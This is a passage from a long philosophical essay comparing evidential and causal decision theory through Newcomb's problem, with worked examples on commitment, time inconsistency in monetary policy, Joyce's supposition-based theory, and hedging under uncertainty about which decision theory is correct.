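Still, EDT does not itself impose this requirement. Suppose the agent facing the 90%-accurate predictor can either stop thinking now and take one box, or keep thinking until she takes both. By her present conditional probabilities, the first plan is worth $900,000 and the second $101,000. EDT recommends stopping, for much the same reason that it recommended paying the predictor not to reveal what was in the box. If she must keep thinking anyway, that is because of a further norm against avoiding information.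 With that norm, an evidential theorist can reach CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem without using causal weights, provided she comes to know herself well enough. The two theories still differ for agents with less self-knowledge and in cases like Sobel's and Khan's, so this does not reduce EDT to CDT.

Many evidential theorists don't want this reconciliation. Sobel describes their response to Newcomb's problem as "Just one box for me, thank you." They think EDT was right to recommend one box, and they see an argument for taking both as a way to lose a million dollars. But they can't dismiss Huttegger's argument just because they dislike its conclusion. If an agent's self-knowledge screens off her choice from the prediction, EDT recommends taking both boxes, and she would have to give up EDT to justify taking one. A committed one-boxer therefore has to say that, however carefully she examines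 her own mind, her choice is still evidence about what the predictor found there.

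## Is Newcomb's problem two different problems under one description?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games because they make different assumptions about the joint probability of the choice and the prediction. A one-boxer who insists that her choice is evidence about the prediction is making one such assumption. On their view, Newcomb's description doesn't specify which game the agent is in, and each game has one correct answer under ordinary expected utility theory. A forum post, *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, likewise describes the camps as talking past each other. If this is right, the conflict is no reason to look for a new theory.

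### Fearful and Realist

Write y for the agent's choice and g for the prediction. Probability theory lets us split their joint probability in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g | y)

P(y, g) = P(g) × P(y | g)

Wolpert and Benford imagine two reasoners, Fearful and Realist. Fearful thinks that the predictor sets P(g | y), which is how accurate the prediction is for each choice. She thinks that she sets only P(y), the probability of each choice. If t is her probability of taking both boxes, her expected payoff against a 90%-accurate predictor is:

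t × $101,000 + (1 − t) × $900,000

This is highest when t = 0, so she should take one box.

Realist starts from the fact that the predictor has finished and she cannot see the result. She concludes that she can take both boxes with any probability h she likes, and that h is the same whatever the prediction was. The predictor sets only P(g). If q is the probability that it foresaw one box, her expected payoff is:

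q × $1,000,000 + h × $1,000

This is highest when h = 1, whatever q is, so she should take both.

Both reasoners maximise expected utility. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the dominance principle and the expected utility principle never conflict once the game is specified. They think the puzzle seems paradoxical because its wording leads people to combine the games.

### Why the games don't combine

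The combination would be a game in which the predictor is accurate and the agent's choice is also independent of the prediction. Let a be the predictor's accuracy for either choice. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Agent takes both | Agent takes one |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresaw both | a × t | (1 − a) × (1 − t) |
| Predictor foresaw one | (1 − a) × t | a × (1 − t) |

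If the choice is independent of the prediction, the ratio of the left cell to the right cell must be the same in both rows. When t is neither 0 nor 1, we can cancel it, which leaves:

a / (1 − a) = (1 − a) / a

This is true only if a = ½. A predictor more accurate than a coin toss is therefore incompatible with Realist's freedom to choose h, unless she is certain what she will do. Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of a perfect predictor a red herring, since the games are incompatible at almost any accuracy. Suppose Realist decides to take both boxes with a probability of three quarters, independently of the prediction. Her choice of h then limits the predictor to 75% accuracy, which it achieves by predicting both boxes every time.

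The pair published the argument in *Synthese* in 2013. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), a fuller text, considers three ways of merging the games. If each player may use strategies from both games, some pairs of strategies contradict each other. If the agent sets P(y) and the predictor sets P(g) independently of it, the result is Realist's game. If the agent sets h while the predictor sets its own accuracy, the proof above applies, leaving only the two certain choices, of which taking one box pays more.

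### Who controls which probability?

The proof is correct, but the exception for certain choices shows how little it settles. Suppose an agent has finished deliberating and is certain that she will take both boxes, and the predictor is 90% accurate. There is then a 10% chance that it foresaw one box. Her choice is independent of the prediction in the trivial sense that she has no chance of choosing anything else. Both descriptions are true of her. Fearful and Realist agree that she can expect $101,000, but still disagree about whether she should change her mind:

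| | Keep to both boxes | Switch to one box |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful keeps the accuracy fixed | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| Realist keeps the chance of each prediction fixed | $101,000 | $100,000 |

So the two recommendations can come from the same joint distribution, combined with different opinions about what would stay the same if she chose differently. Evidential and causal theorists were arguing about this before anyone drew a Bayes net. Wolpert and Benford say that their solution does without controversial notions such as causality and free will. But they also say that one joint distribution can generally be written as more than one Bayes net. A factorization favours neither choice until someone adds who *sets* which factor, and it is hard to see what "sets" could mean here if it isn't causal.

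Realist is also a poor model of a causal decision theorist, because she believes that her choice is probabilistically independent of the prediction. Lewis's formula doesn't require this belief, and the causal theorists in the earlier sections accept that taking one box is strong evidence of a million. They claim only that the choice doesn't influence the prediction. In a graph where the agent's earlier state causes both her choice and the prediction, this claim is true and the predictor can still be accurate. Wolpert and Benford don't consider this graph because they only consider graphs with two variables. Their proof that accuracy conflicts with probabilistic independence therefore doesn't undermine the causal theorist's case for two-boxing, which requires only causal independence.

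They regard it as a strength that nothing in their analysis depends on the prediction coming first. The "predictor" could fill the box after watching the agent choose. Fearful would then worry that it can see what she does, and Realist would believe that she can hide it. Suppose a camera identifies the agent's choice correctly 90% of the time, and a machine then fills the box according to the camera's report. CDT now recommends taking one box, because the choice affects what goes into it. If the same 90% comes from a brain scan the night before, CDT recommends taking both. The probabilities of report given choice are identical in the two cases, so an analysis that treats them alike leaves out whether the choice affects the box's contents, and CDT's advice depends on that.

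A later article in *Synthese* builds on Wolpert and Benford's and, according to its abstract, quoted in ICFO's *New publication in Synthese*, makes a crucial correction to their proof. The abstract also claims that Newcomb's formulation lacks causal information, and that the apparent dilemma disappears once we supply it. But even if we specify that a common cause links the choice and the prediction and that neither influences the other, Lewis would still take both boxes and a committed evidential theorist would still take one.

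More detail does help a reader who is unsure about the causal facts. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, treats the problem as a game in which the agent is unsure who moves first, and finds that a risk-neutral agent should take one box if her probability that the predictor moves second exceeds a threshold. With the usual prizes, the threshold can be very low. Let m be her probability that the predictor fills the box after she chooses and always matches her choice. In that case, taking one box is better by $999,000, whereas if the predictor moved first, taking both is better by $1,000. So she should take one box when m is above a thousandth, and a causal theorist can accept every step of this argument. Some people who say they would take one box may simply suspect a trick of this kind, in which case they disagree with two-boxers about the facts of the story rather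 than about rational choice. The relevant one-boxers here are those who would still take one box when certain that the predictor moved first.

### Committing before the prediction

In the usual story, the agent also learns about the boxes only after the predictor has examined her, but many one-boxers seem to imagine a different story. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were following EDT. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there. Many came to agree that this reasoning would support one-boxing even if both boxes were transparent, where EDT recommends taking both.

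That argument is sound if the agent hears about the game in time and can bind herself. Binding, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne use the term, makes her later self carry out the plan without deciding anything. Suppose the predictor will be 90% accurate about whatever she ends up doing. Being bound to one box is then worth $900,000 and being bound to both is worth $101,000, the same as EDT's earlier figures for the acts themselves. These are causal expected values as well as evidential ones, because the commitment comes before the scan and affects its result. Being bound to one box is therefore better according to both theories. A causal agent who expects to take both boxes otherwise should pay up to $799,000 to bind herself. For an evidential agent who expects to take one box anyway, binding is worth paying for only if it makes her easier to predict. If it raised the accuracy to 99%, it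 would be worth $90,000. But with transparent boxes she needs it as much as the causal agent does, because she too would take both once she saw the money, and a good predictor would know that.

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, bases his solution on this difference in timing. Before the predictor has gathered its information, the agent should commit herself to taking one box, because she can still influence whether the million goes in. Afterwards she should take both. CDT gives the same advice if the commitment doesn't hold. The advice is coherent because the agent first chooses what the predictor will find and later chooses whether to take $1,000.

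### The same problem in economics

Economists call this structure time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, define a policy as consistent if it is the best one in every period, given what has already happened and that later policies will be chosen in the same way. They show that a consistent policy is generally not the best available. The committee's background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) calls this the article's key insight.

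In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, it does best to build dams to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses. If the government were known to refuse, nobody would move in and it would need no dams. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expected that would have put less into inventing.

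Their main example concerns inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate when inflation is higher than people expected, and rises above it when inflation is lower:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Suppose the natural rate is 5%, λ is 1, and society's loss is unemployment plus one eighth of the square of inflation. The government then minimises the loss by choosing 4% inflation, whatever the public expects. The table compares 4% inflation with stable prices. Lower numbers are better.

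| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps prices stable | 5 | 9 |
| Government chooses 4% inflation | 3 | 7 |

Inflation is better by 2 in either column, just as taking both boxes is better by $1,000. But if the public foresees the policy correctly, a government that keeps prices stable loses 5 and one that inflates loses 7. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government considers the whole future at every step, so the problem isn't short-sightedness. But nothing makes the government count how the expectation of its present act affected what people did earlier. Their argument works even if the public can only partly predict the policy.

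Their remedy is a rule that removes the government's discretion. They insist that the best plan is one the government will later have reason to abandon, and they don't say that a government with full discretion would be irrational to inflate once expectations are fixed. An economist can explain the value of central bank rules this way without revising CDT.

Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, calls the theory of rational expectations a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) disagree in this example if the government cannot commit to a policy in advance. Suppose the public has already formed its expectation, and is right with probability a whichever policy the government adopts. EDT assigns an expected loss of 9 − 4a to stability and 3 + 4a to inflation, so it recommends stability when a is above 75%, while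 CDT recommends inflation whatever the value of a.

Real governments are rarely in quite this position. If they inflate this year, people will expect more inflation next year, which gives a causal theorist a reason for restraint. A government that can read surveys and wage settlements also knows roughly what the public already expects. Its choice then provides little further evidence about those expectations, so EDT recommends inflation too. The two theories conflict sharply only if the government can neither observe present expectations nor influence later ones.

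### Too late to commit

None of this helps an agent who first hears of the boxes after the scan. She can see that it would have been good to be bound to one box, but it doesn't follow that she should now act as if she had been. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) defends the problem's legitimacy and compares it with the toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day, whether or not you go on to drink it. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Burgess argues that you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. Schwarz similarly says of binding that a rational agent might end up taking one box but can't rationally decide to.

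Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, object to treating a decision as separate from what came before it. They argue that a rational person's intentions and other attitudes are coherent over time, and that a decision is an extended process, like a golf swing that must include a follow-through after the ball has gone. Because this coherence links the choice to the prediction through a common cause, they conclude that the standard argument for taking both boxes is mistaken. The comparison explains well why choices are predictable, but a golfer follows through because planning to stop at the ball would spoil the stroke. If she found that she could stop after impact without spoiling it, and someone offered her $1,000 to do so, the flight of the ball would give her no reason to refuse. A two-boxer will say that the prediction likewise gives no reason to leave the second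 box.

Schwarz attributes to Wolfgang Spohn the proposal that everyone should commit to one-boxing in advance, in case they ever meet such a predictor. He answers it with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge case, since leaving one behind gains nothing. With a 90%-accurate predictor, someone disposed to two-box in the original problem then expects $901,000, and someone disposed to one-box expects $101,000. The one-boxing disposition therefore loses $800,000 in the Revenge case and gains $799,000 in the original. Whether to acquire it depends almost entirely on which case is more likely, and Schwarz thinks we have no idea. One commenter replied that people reward trustworthy characters all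 the time and hardly ever punish them. If so, that supports becoming trustworthy while others are still forming their opinion of you, which CDT also supports. An agent whom the predictor has already examined needs another reason to take one box, such as EDT's or one based on choosing policies instead of acts.

### Do the theories part only in impossible cases?

Some people in forum discussions have concluded from this that the two theories conflict less than they seem to. Both theories recommend committing to one box in advance. If it is too late for that, they say, the theories still recommend the same act in most versions of the story, and differ only in versions where the metaphysics is doubtful. In those versions, the predictor would have to be nearly perfect without seeing the future, perhaps by running a simulation detailed enough to predict a two-boxer's rare lapses but not so detailed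 that it is conscious.

The worry about simulation has some force, because an agent who thinks she may be the simulation should think that her choice may cause the million to be there. If she cares about the real person's winnings and thinks the chance that she is simulated is more than about one in a thousand, CDT itself recommends taking one box. But the predictor doesn't have to simulate anyone, and with the usual prizes it only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. It does need information about the agent that she lacks. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) makes a related point about a predictor that has all the player's data and more, finding that the case for one box depends on what the player believes about the extra data.

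Such cases might arise in ordinary life without a predictor. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ only in inessential details. A partner who thinks as you do replaces the predictor, and her silence replaces the million. With the prison terms from the first prisoner case (five years each if both confess), EDT recommends silence once you are more than two-thirds confident that she will choose as you do, whichever you choose. That level of similarity between two people requires nothing metaphysically odd.

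However, the similarity is easy to overestimate from how often partners make the same choice. Suppose 90% of prisoners confess, and each decides independently of her partner. Partners will still make the same choice 82% of the time, because in most pairs both confess. But a prisoner who stays silent has only a 10% chance that her partner does too. The theories conflict only if the partner's silence is much more likely given the agent's own silence than given her confession, even after she accounts for everything she knows about herself.

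Voting may be a more familiar example. In an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, you value your candidate's victory at 100 and her defeat at −100, and the trouble of voting has a disutility of 1. You expect a close election, but you are about 99.99% sure that it won't come down to one vote. You also think that between 1% and 2% of her supporters will make the same decision as you, for the same reasons. The causal benefit of your vote is at most about 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02, far less than the disutility of voting, so CDT recommends staying at home. EDT recommends voting if your decision to vote would raise your confidence in her victory by more than half a percentage point. If she has a million supporters, you expect 10,000 to 20,000 of them to decide as you do, and that many votes could easily decide a close election.

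You may already know that other people are wavering over whether to vote and weighing the same considerations as you. How much evidence your decision gives you about theirs depends on what settles it. If a headache or a rainy street settles it, your choice is weak evidence about theirs. It is good evidence only if the reasoning itself settles the matter and you couldn't have predicted where that reasoning would lead. That is possible, but turnout figures can't show it.

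Most voters also care about more than the result. A commenter on Schwarz's post wrote that Newcomb-like cases may seem common because we treat utility as just money or years in prison, when real people care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing. In the voting example, a sense of duty worth 1 is enough to offset the trouble of voting and make CDT recommend voting too. The theories still give opposite advice to an unusual but possible voter, a supporter who cares only about the outcome and her own convenience and who cannot tell what like-minded people will conclude until she has reached a conclusion herself.

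## Can one theory contain both?

Even if EDT and CDT do give some agents opposite advice, a more general theory might contain them both. James Joyce's theory is the strongest candidate, because it derives both from one formula by changing what it means to suppose that one performs an act. Other philosophers have looked for a position between EDT and CDT, or kept both and tried to combine their advice.

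### Two ways to suppose an act

Suppose that the needle of a barometer is low. If you suppose this as a fact you have learned, you should expect rain. If you suppose that someone pushes the needle down, your opinion about the weather should stay as it was. Joyce's theory allows for both kinds of supposition. Write P(W ‖ A) for the probability of an outcome W on the supposition that the agent performs A, and u(W) for the utility of that outcome:

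Value of A = sum over W of P(W ‖ A) × u(W)

The double bar can stand for either kind of supposition, within limits. Fusco (2023) explains that the probabilities under the supposition of A must obey the laws of probability and give A a probability of 1. Joyce also requires that supposing A never lowers the probability of a possibility in which the agent performs A.

An agent can suppose an act as something she has learned or as a change she makes. In the first case, she rules out every possibility in which she doesn't perform the act and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This is ordinary conditional probability, and it gives EDT. In the second case, she moves the probability of each possibility in which she doesn't perform the act to the nearest one in which she does. Philosophers call this imaging, and it gives CDT if "nearest" means that everything outside her influence stays the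 same. The table shows both methods for an undecided agent who faces the 90%-accurate predictor and supposes that she takes one box.

| | Before supposing | As a fact learned | As a change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Taking one box is therefore worth $900,000 on the first supposition and $500,000 on the second, as it was in Lewis's two formulas.

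The requirements on supposition don't determine which possibilities are nearest. Suppose someone holds fixed whether the predictor is right, rather than what it predicted. The 0.45 for "both boxes, empty", where the predictor was right, then moves to "one box, million there", and the 0.05 for "both boxes, million there" moves to "one box, empty". Imaging now gives 0.9 and 0.1, the same as EDT. The formula yields CDT only if the theorist has already decided to hold the prediction fixed rather than its accuracy.

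Lewis's formula requires the same decision, but in the choice of states. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", the formula gives the same values as EDT. Lewis prevented this by allowing only dependency hypotheses as states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce has a causal formula that gives an act the same value however one divides up the states. This is an improvement, because the advice no longer depends on how someone draws the table. The formula still relies on causal judgments, but they now go into the imaging.

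### What the theorem proves

Joyce thinks no decision theory is complete without a representation theorem. EDT had a good one, due to Ethan Bolker, but the theorems available for CDT relied on assumptions that Joyce found implausible. Armendt, for example, adopted an axiom on which, for any two events, some act would be preferable given the first event to the same act given the second. Joyce objects with a case in which the first event is an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and the second is a thousand years of peace, and suggests that no act could make up the difference.

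Joyce's own theorem builds on Bolker's. It starts from two rankings, one of beliefs and one of preferences, that both compare things under suppositions. An agent might think rain more likely supposing it is cloudy than supposing it is clear, and prefer a walk supposing it is dry to one supposing it is wet. Some of the axioms require each ranking to be coherent. Others are structural, such as the requirement that the agent can compare any two items. Few people can do this, so Joyce would ask only that their opinions can be extended to a complete ranking without contradiction.

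If both rankings meet the axioms, exactly one supposition function P(· ‖ ·) represents the beliefs, and the values computed from it match the preferences. The utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of a unit and a zero point.

The two rankings make the result more informative than a theorem about preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose evidence has led him to assign heads a probability of 40%, but who is confused about bets on the coin and bets as if the probability were 60%. A theorem based only on preferences could represent him as maximising expected utility with the wrong probabilities. Joyce's probabilities must match the man's beliefs as well as his bets, so no single probability function would represent him.

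EDT results from adding an axiom about comparative beliefs that turns the supposition function into ordinary conditional probability. CDT results from adding whatever axioms capture the agent's causal beliefs. Joyce mentions a natural one, based on the agent's confidence in statements about what would happen if she acted, and notes that different accounts of causation would support stronger ones. His proof needs only the general axioms, not these additions. A consistent one-boxer and a consistent two-boxer can therefore both satisfy every general axiom, and neither can use the theorem to show that the other is irrational.

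Evidential theorists do gain a way to compare acts that an agent is certain she won't perform. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes can't compare the acts she has rejected, because conditional probabilities are undefined for acts with a probability of zero. Joyce's supposition function can be defined for such acts, so she can still judge that taking only the opaque box would have been better news than taking neither box.

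Other theorists have built frameworks with similar aims. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, derives the theories of Savage, Ramsey and Jeffrey as special cases of one model. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, start from preferences over interventions and derive the agent's causal judgments from them. That starting point suits a causal theorist, but a one-boxer who doubts that her choice is an intervention has no reason to describe her options that way.

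### Chance and credence

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes a closer relation between the theories, in which CDT stands to EDT as chance stands to credence. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to that chance. Lewis allowed an exception for people with direct information about the outcome, such as from a reliable crystal ball. If the ball shows a fair coin landing heads, you should expect heads, even though the chance of heads is one half.

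Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's two-boxing in some decisions. Suppose you can bet on heads at one of two tables. The first pays $100 if you win and the second pays $150. A seer who is right 99% of the time has told you that the coin will land heads if you bet at the first table and tails if you bet at the second. The bets are worth $50 and $75 if you go by the chances, but $99 and $1.50 if you go by the seer. If direct information should override the chances, it seems you should choose the first table. But CDT recommends the second, because your choice of table has no influence on the coin.

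Price's remedy follows a suggestion by Ned Hall about chance. Hall would say that the chances themselves are strange in a world with reliable crystal balls, and Price would say the same of causation in Newcomb's problem. Price defines causation partly by the way an agent's causal beliefs constrain the conditional credences that EDT needs. The two theories then agree on taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem and two boxes in realistic cases.

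Price expects both sides to call this a verbal trick, and a two-boxer has some reason to. She can let him use the word "cause" as he likes and point out that a friend who has looked inside the opaque box would still advise her to take both. She can also resist the argument about the crystal ball. When the ball shows heads, CDT treats that information like any other evidence about a state. The seer's information is different because it links the result to the agent's choice, and the two theories disagree about whether such links should count. Adam Bales, like Gallow, has argued that CDT can handle foreknowledge without Price's addition. The proposal is more attractive to someone who already thinks that causation matters only because it guides action, since she would find it odd if her causal beliefs led her away from the result she expects to be better.

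### Is there a stable middle position?

In 2011, Dorothy Edgington proposed a theory with a causal part and an evidential part. She wanted to keep CDT's advice about the smoking gene and avoid some newer cases in which CDT seems to go wrong. Her weight for a consequence C is the probability, on the assumption that the agent does A, that A will help to bring C about. If A → C means that A causally influences C, the formula is:

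Value of A = sum over C of P(A → C | A) × u(C)

Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, applies this formula to the smoking gene. A long life has a utility of 10, a short life 0, and smoking adds 1 to either. The agent has a 60% chance of cancer, and so of a short life, if she smokes, and a 20% chance if she quits. The consequences have to include everything she cares about, so one of them is "a short life with the pleasure of smoking". Smoking doesn't shorten her life, but it does cause the pleasure, so Mohajeri counts it as an influence on the combination. The weights are then the ordinary conditional probabilities:

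Smoking: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5

Quitting: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

The theory therefore recommends quitting, as EDT does. Edgington had calculated 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting. For smoking, she started with a short life, gave it zero weight because smoking wouldn't cause it, and gave all the weight to a long life. For quitting, she started with a long life, gave it zero weight for the same reason, and gave all the weight to a short life. If she had started with the other consequence each time, smoking would have been worth 1 and quitting 10.

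An obvious response is to deny that smoking influences the combination merely by causing the pleasure, but Mohajeri's second argument doesn't assume that it does. Edgington's weight for a consequence, P(A → C | A), can never exceed EDT's weight, P(C | A), because if the agent does A and A brings about C, then C happens. EDT's weights add up to 1, so if any of Edgington's is lower, hers add up to less than 1 and the result isn't an average of the consequences. In the smoking case, if smoking brings about neither a short life with the pleasure nor a long life with it, both weights are zero and so is the value of smoking. Edgington told Mohajeri by email that her calculation was not a proper way of averaging and that she hoped there was one.

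She might do better to give up averaging and count only the difference an act makes. Smoking would then score 1 for the pleasure and 0 for cancer, which is the causal answer. But this needs a baseline for measuring the difference, and it works only if pleasure and length of life contribute to utility separately. Mohajeri's argument shows that one can't reach a position between EDT and CDT by putting causal statements into an average and then conditioning on the act. It doesn't rule out a theory that counts only differences, or show that every other middle position fails.

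### Adding up the advice

Robert Nozick tried in 1993 to combine the theories' values instead of their concepts. According to MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, he held that EDT and CDT both have genuine normative force, and proposed weights to measure how much force each has. If w is the weight of EDT:

Combined value of A = w × EDT's value + (1 − w) × CDT's value

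With the 90%-accurate predictor and the usual prizes, EDT favours one box by $799,000 and CDT favours both by $1,000, so the weighted sum favours one box if w, the weight on EDT, is more than 1/800. If the transparent box held $700,000 instead, EDT would favour one box by $100,000 and CDT would favour both by $700,000, so w would have to be more than 7/8. Many people feel more inclined to take both boxes as the sure amount grows. Neither theory alone explains this, because each gives the same verdict in both cases.

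With two acts, the sum always agrees with EDT or CDT, but with three it can disagree with both. Suppose the opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the agent may take it alone, with an extra $25, or with an extra $40. Her credence that the box contains the $100 is 0.5 overall, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 conditional on these three choices respectively.

| | EDT's value | CDT's value | Sum with equal weights |
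|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $90 | $50 | $70 |
| With $25 | $85 | $75 | $80 |
| With $40 | $50 | $90 | $70 |

EDT recommends the first act, CDT recommends the third, and the sum favors the second. Nozick's proposal is therefore a rival to both theories as well as a formula that covers them. Its weakness is that it does not determine w, even though its advice in Newcomb's problem can depend on whether w is 0.001 or 0.002.

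William MacAskill gave the weights a clearer meaning in 2016 by making them credences. An agent who is unsure which theory is correct should weight each theory's value for an act by her credence in that theory, and choose the act with the highest total. Evidence can bear on these credences. For example, more decision theorists accept CDT than EDT, but enough well-informed people accept EDT that near-certainty in CDT looks unreasonable.

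MacAskill and colleagues support this kind of hedging with a pair of cases. In one, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a life-saving cure, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes for the gum seems reckless. In the other, the transparent box also holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds the gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Here, leaving the transparent box behind seems reckless. In both cases, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking two. MacAskill and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher according to EDT.

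These reactions could also come from uncertainty about the story rather than about rationality. Someone who is certain of CDT would still leave the gum if she suspected very slightly that her choice affects what is in the box, because a tiny chance of saving a million people is worth more than gum.

Their example of paying for information avoids this difficulty. A book from the year 10,000 costs $5 and contains a proof, which will convince anyone, of the correct decision theory. The agent's choice puts ten lives at stake according to EDT and one according to CDT, and she will forget the book afterwards. According to EDT, buying the book and then taking one box is worse than taking one box now, and according to CDT, buying it and then taking both boxes is worse than taking both now. Yet refusing to spend the $5 seems reckless for someone who doesn't know which theory is right. She is sure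 of every fact about the boxes, so only uncertainty about the theories can explain the book's value.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

If an agent should hedge between EDT and CDT, a low credence in EDT can be enough to make her follow it. Suppose she has 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT, and that EDT favours one act by 1,000 lives while CDT favours the other by one life. Weighted by credence, the first act's advantage is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives, and the second's is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 lives. With these credences, the acts would tie if EDT favoured the first by only nine times as much as CDT favoured the second.

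MacAskill and colleagues argue that stakes of this size are common for altruists. In their main case, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses if a 99%-accurate predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 9.9 lives and taking both has 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both is better by one life. An agent with 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT should take both, by a narrow margin, since 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 is less than 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

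But the universe is probably very large, and other people who reason as she does may face similar choices. Suppose that taking one box would make her one percentage point more confident that each of them does the same. Each such person then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to EDT's stake, so about 11,264 of them bring it to 1,000 lives. CDT's stake remains at one life, because she can't influence what the others do. Even an agent with only 1% credence in EDT should take one box if there are more than about 1,025 such people. The paper cites an estimate that Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives. The argument applies only to altruists, since someone who wanted the cure only for herself wouldn't care what strangers choose.

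A percentage point may be too much. If the agent already knew how a million similar people had chosen, her own choice would be one more observation, and might change her estimate for everyone else by about a millionth. But a millionth of 8.8 lives, multiplied by 10^16 people who all faced this choice, is still about 88 billion lives. To block the argument on these grounds, she would have to think that her choice is no evidence at all about theirs, or that very few of them will ever face a similar choice.

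Some people may also tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they outnumbered those who resemble her, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she should expect more people to resemble her unless she has reason to think she is special, and that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. Their reply is reasonable when the correlation is strong. But the whole calculation depends on the direction of the correlation, which is much harder to know when the correlation is a millionth or less.

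### Problems for hedging

Someone who weighs EDT's stakes against CDT's needs a common scale for them. Moral philosophers have the same difficulty when they compare how wrong an act is according to two moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier for decision theories, because EDT and CDT disagree about probabilities and not about how good outcomes are. They support this with Joyce's theorem. Supposing something that is certain to be true doesn't change an agent's opinions, whichever kind of supposition she uses, so both theories can take their utilities from her preferences under that supposition.

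This scale doesn't always favour EDT. Suppose you can take $10,000 for charity, and the opaque box may hold another $20,000. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, which he gives to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as your charity does good. With a 99%-accurate predictor, EDT favours taking only the opaque box by $9,600 if you ignore the twin, but by only $4,800 if his choice is certain to match yours. CDT favours taking both boxes by $10,000 in either case.

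But the theories can share a scale for outcomes without being compared in this way. One could instead adjust each theory's values so that the gap between its best and worst acts always counts the same. In any choice between two acts, the agent would then follow whichever theory she found more credible, and the number of people like her would be irrelevant. This method can't explain why the stick of gum seems to make a difference, but it shows that the Wager depends on a substantive view about how to compare theories, and a causal theorist may reject that view.

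The Wager becomes harder to accept as the world gets larger. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of the agent, EDT's stake grows without limit as she considers larger regions around her, while CDT's stays the same. On one leading method for comparing infinite worlds, any credence in EDT above zero is then enough for her to take one box, so even with a credence of one in a billion she would have to act as if she were certain of EDT. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this method conflicts with the very plausible principle that one world is at least as good as another if the same people exist in both and none of them is worse off in it. They reply that those who keep the principle will probably have to accept that many infinite worlds can't be compared.

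Some readers will take this as a reason to one-box, and others as a reason to reject the weighting. A causal theorist may well think a rule is faulty if it lets a view she considers almost certainly false determine her choices. But she can't complain that the rule ignores her opinion, because expected utility theory already requires her to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values when she is uncertain about ordinary facts.

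An agent may also doubt the rule of adding up values by credence, which is itself a view about what to do. On a competing view, My Favourite Theory, she should follow whichever theory she thinks most likely. If she is unsure which rule is right, she seems to need a third rule to choose between them, and then a fourth. The original dispute can also reappear, because her choice may be evidence about which theory is correct. She then has to decide whether to use her credences in the theories conditional on the act, as EDT would, or her unconditional credences, as CDT would. MacAskill and colleagues consider the regress a major challenge and assume that someone will find a solution. Until then, hedging can't replace the choice between EDT and CDT, because an agent needs a view about that choice to hedge.

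### Pluralism

Hedging assumes that one theory is correct and that the agent doesn't know which. Adam Bales rejects this assumption in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*. He argues that it is sometimes indeterminate which acts are rationally permissible, and that EDT and CDT are two ways of making rational permissibility precise. The word "tall" works similarly. Someone may count as tall under one reasonable cutoff but not another, and there is no hidden fact about which cutoff is right. When both theories recommend studying for the exam, the student definitely should study. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible.

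This would explain why people who agree about all the facts have kept up the debate for so long. It also fits well with Joyce's theorem, whose general axioms leave the kind of supposition open. But the theorem doesn't prove that nothing else could settle the matter, and we would also expect a long disagreement if the question had an answer that was hard to find.

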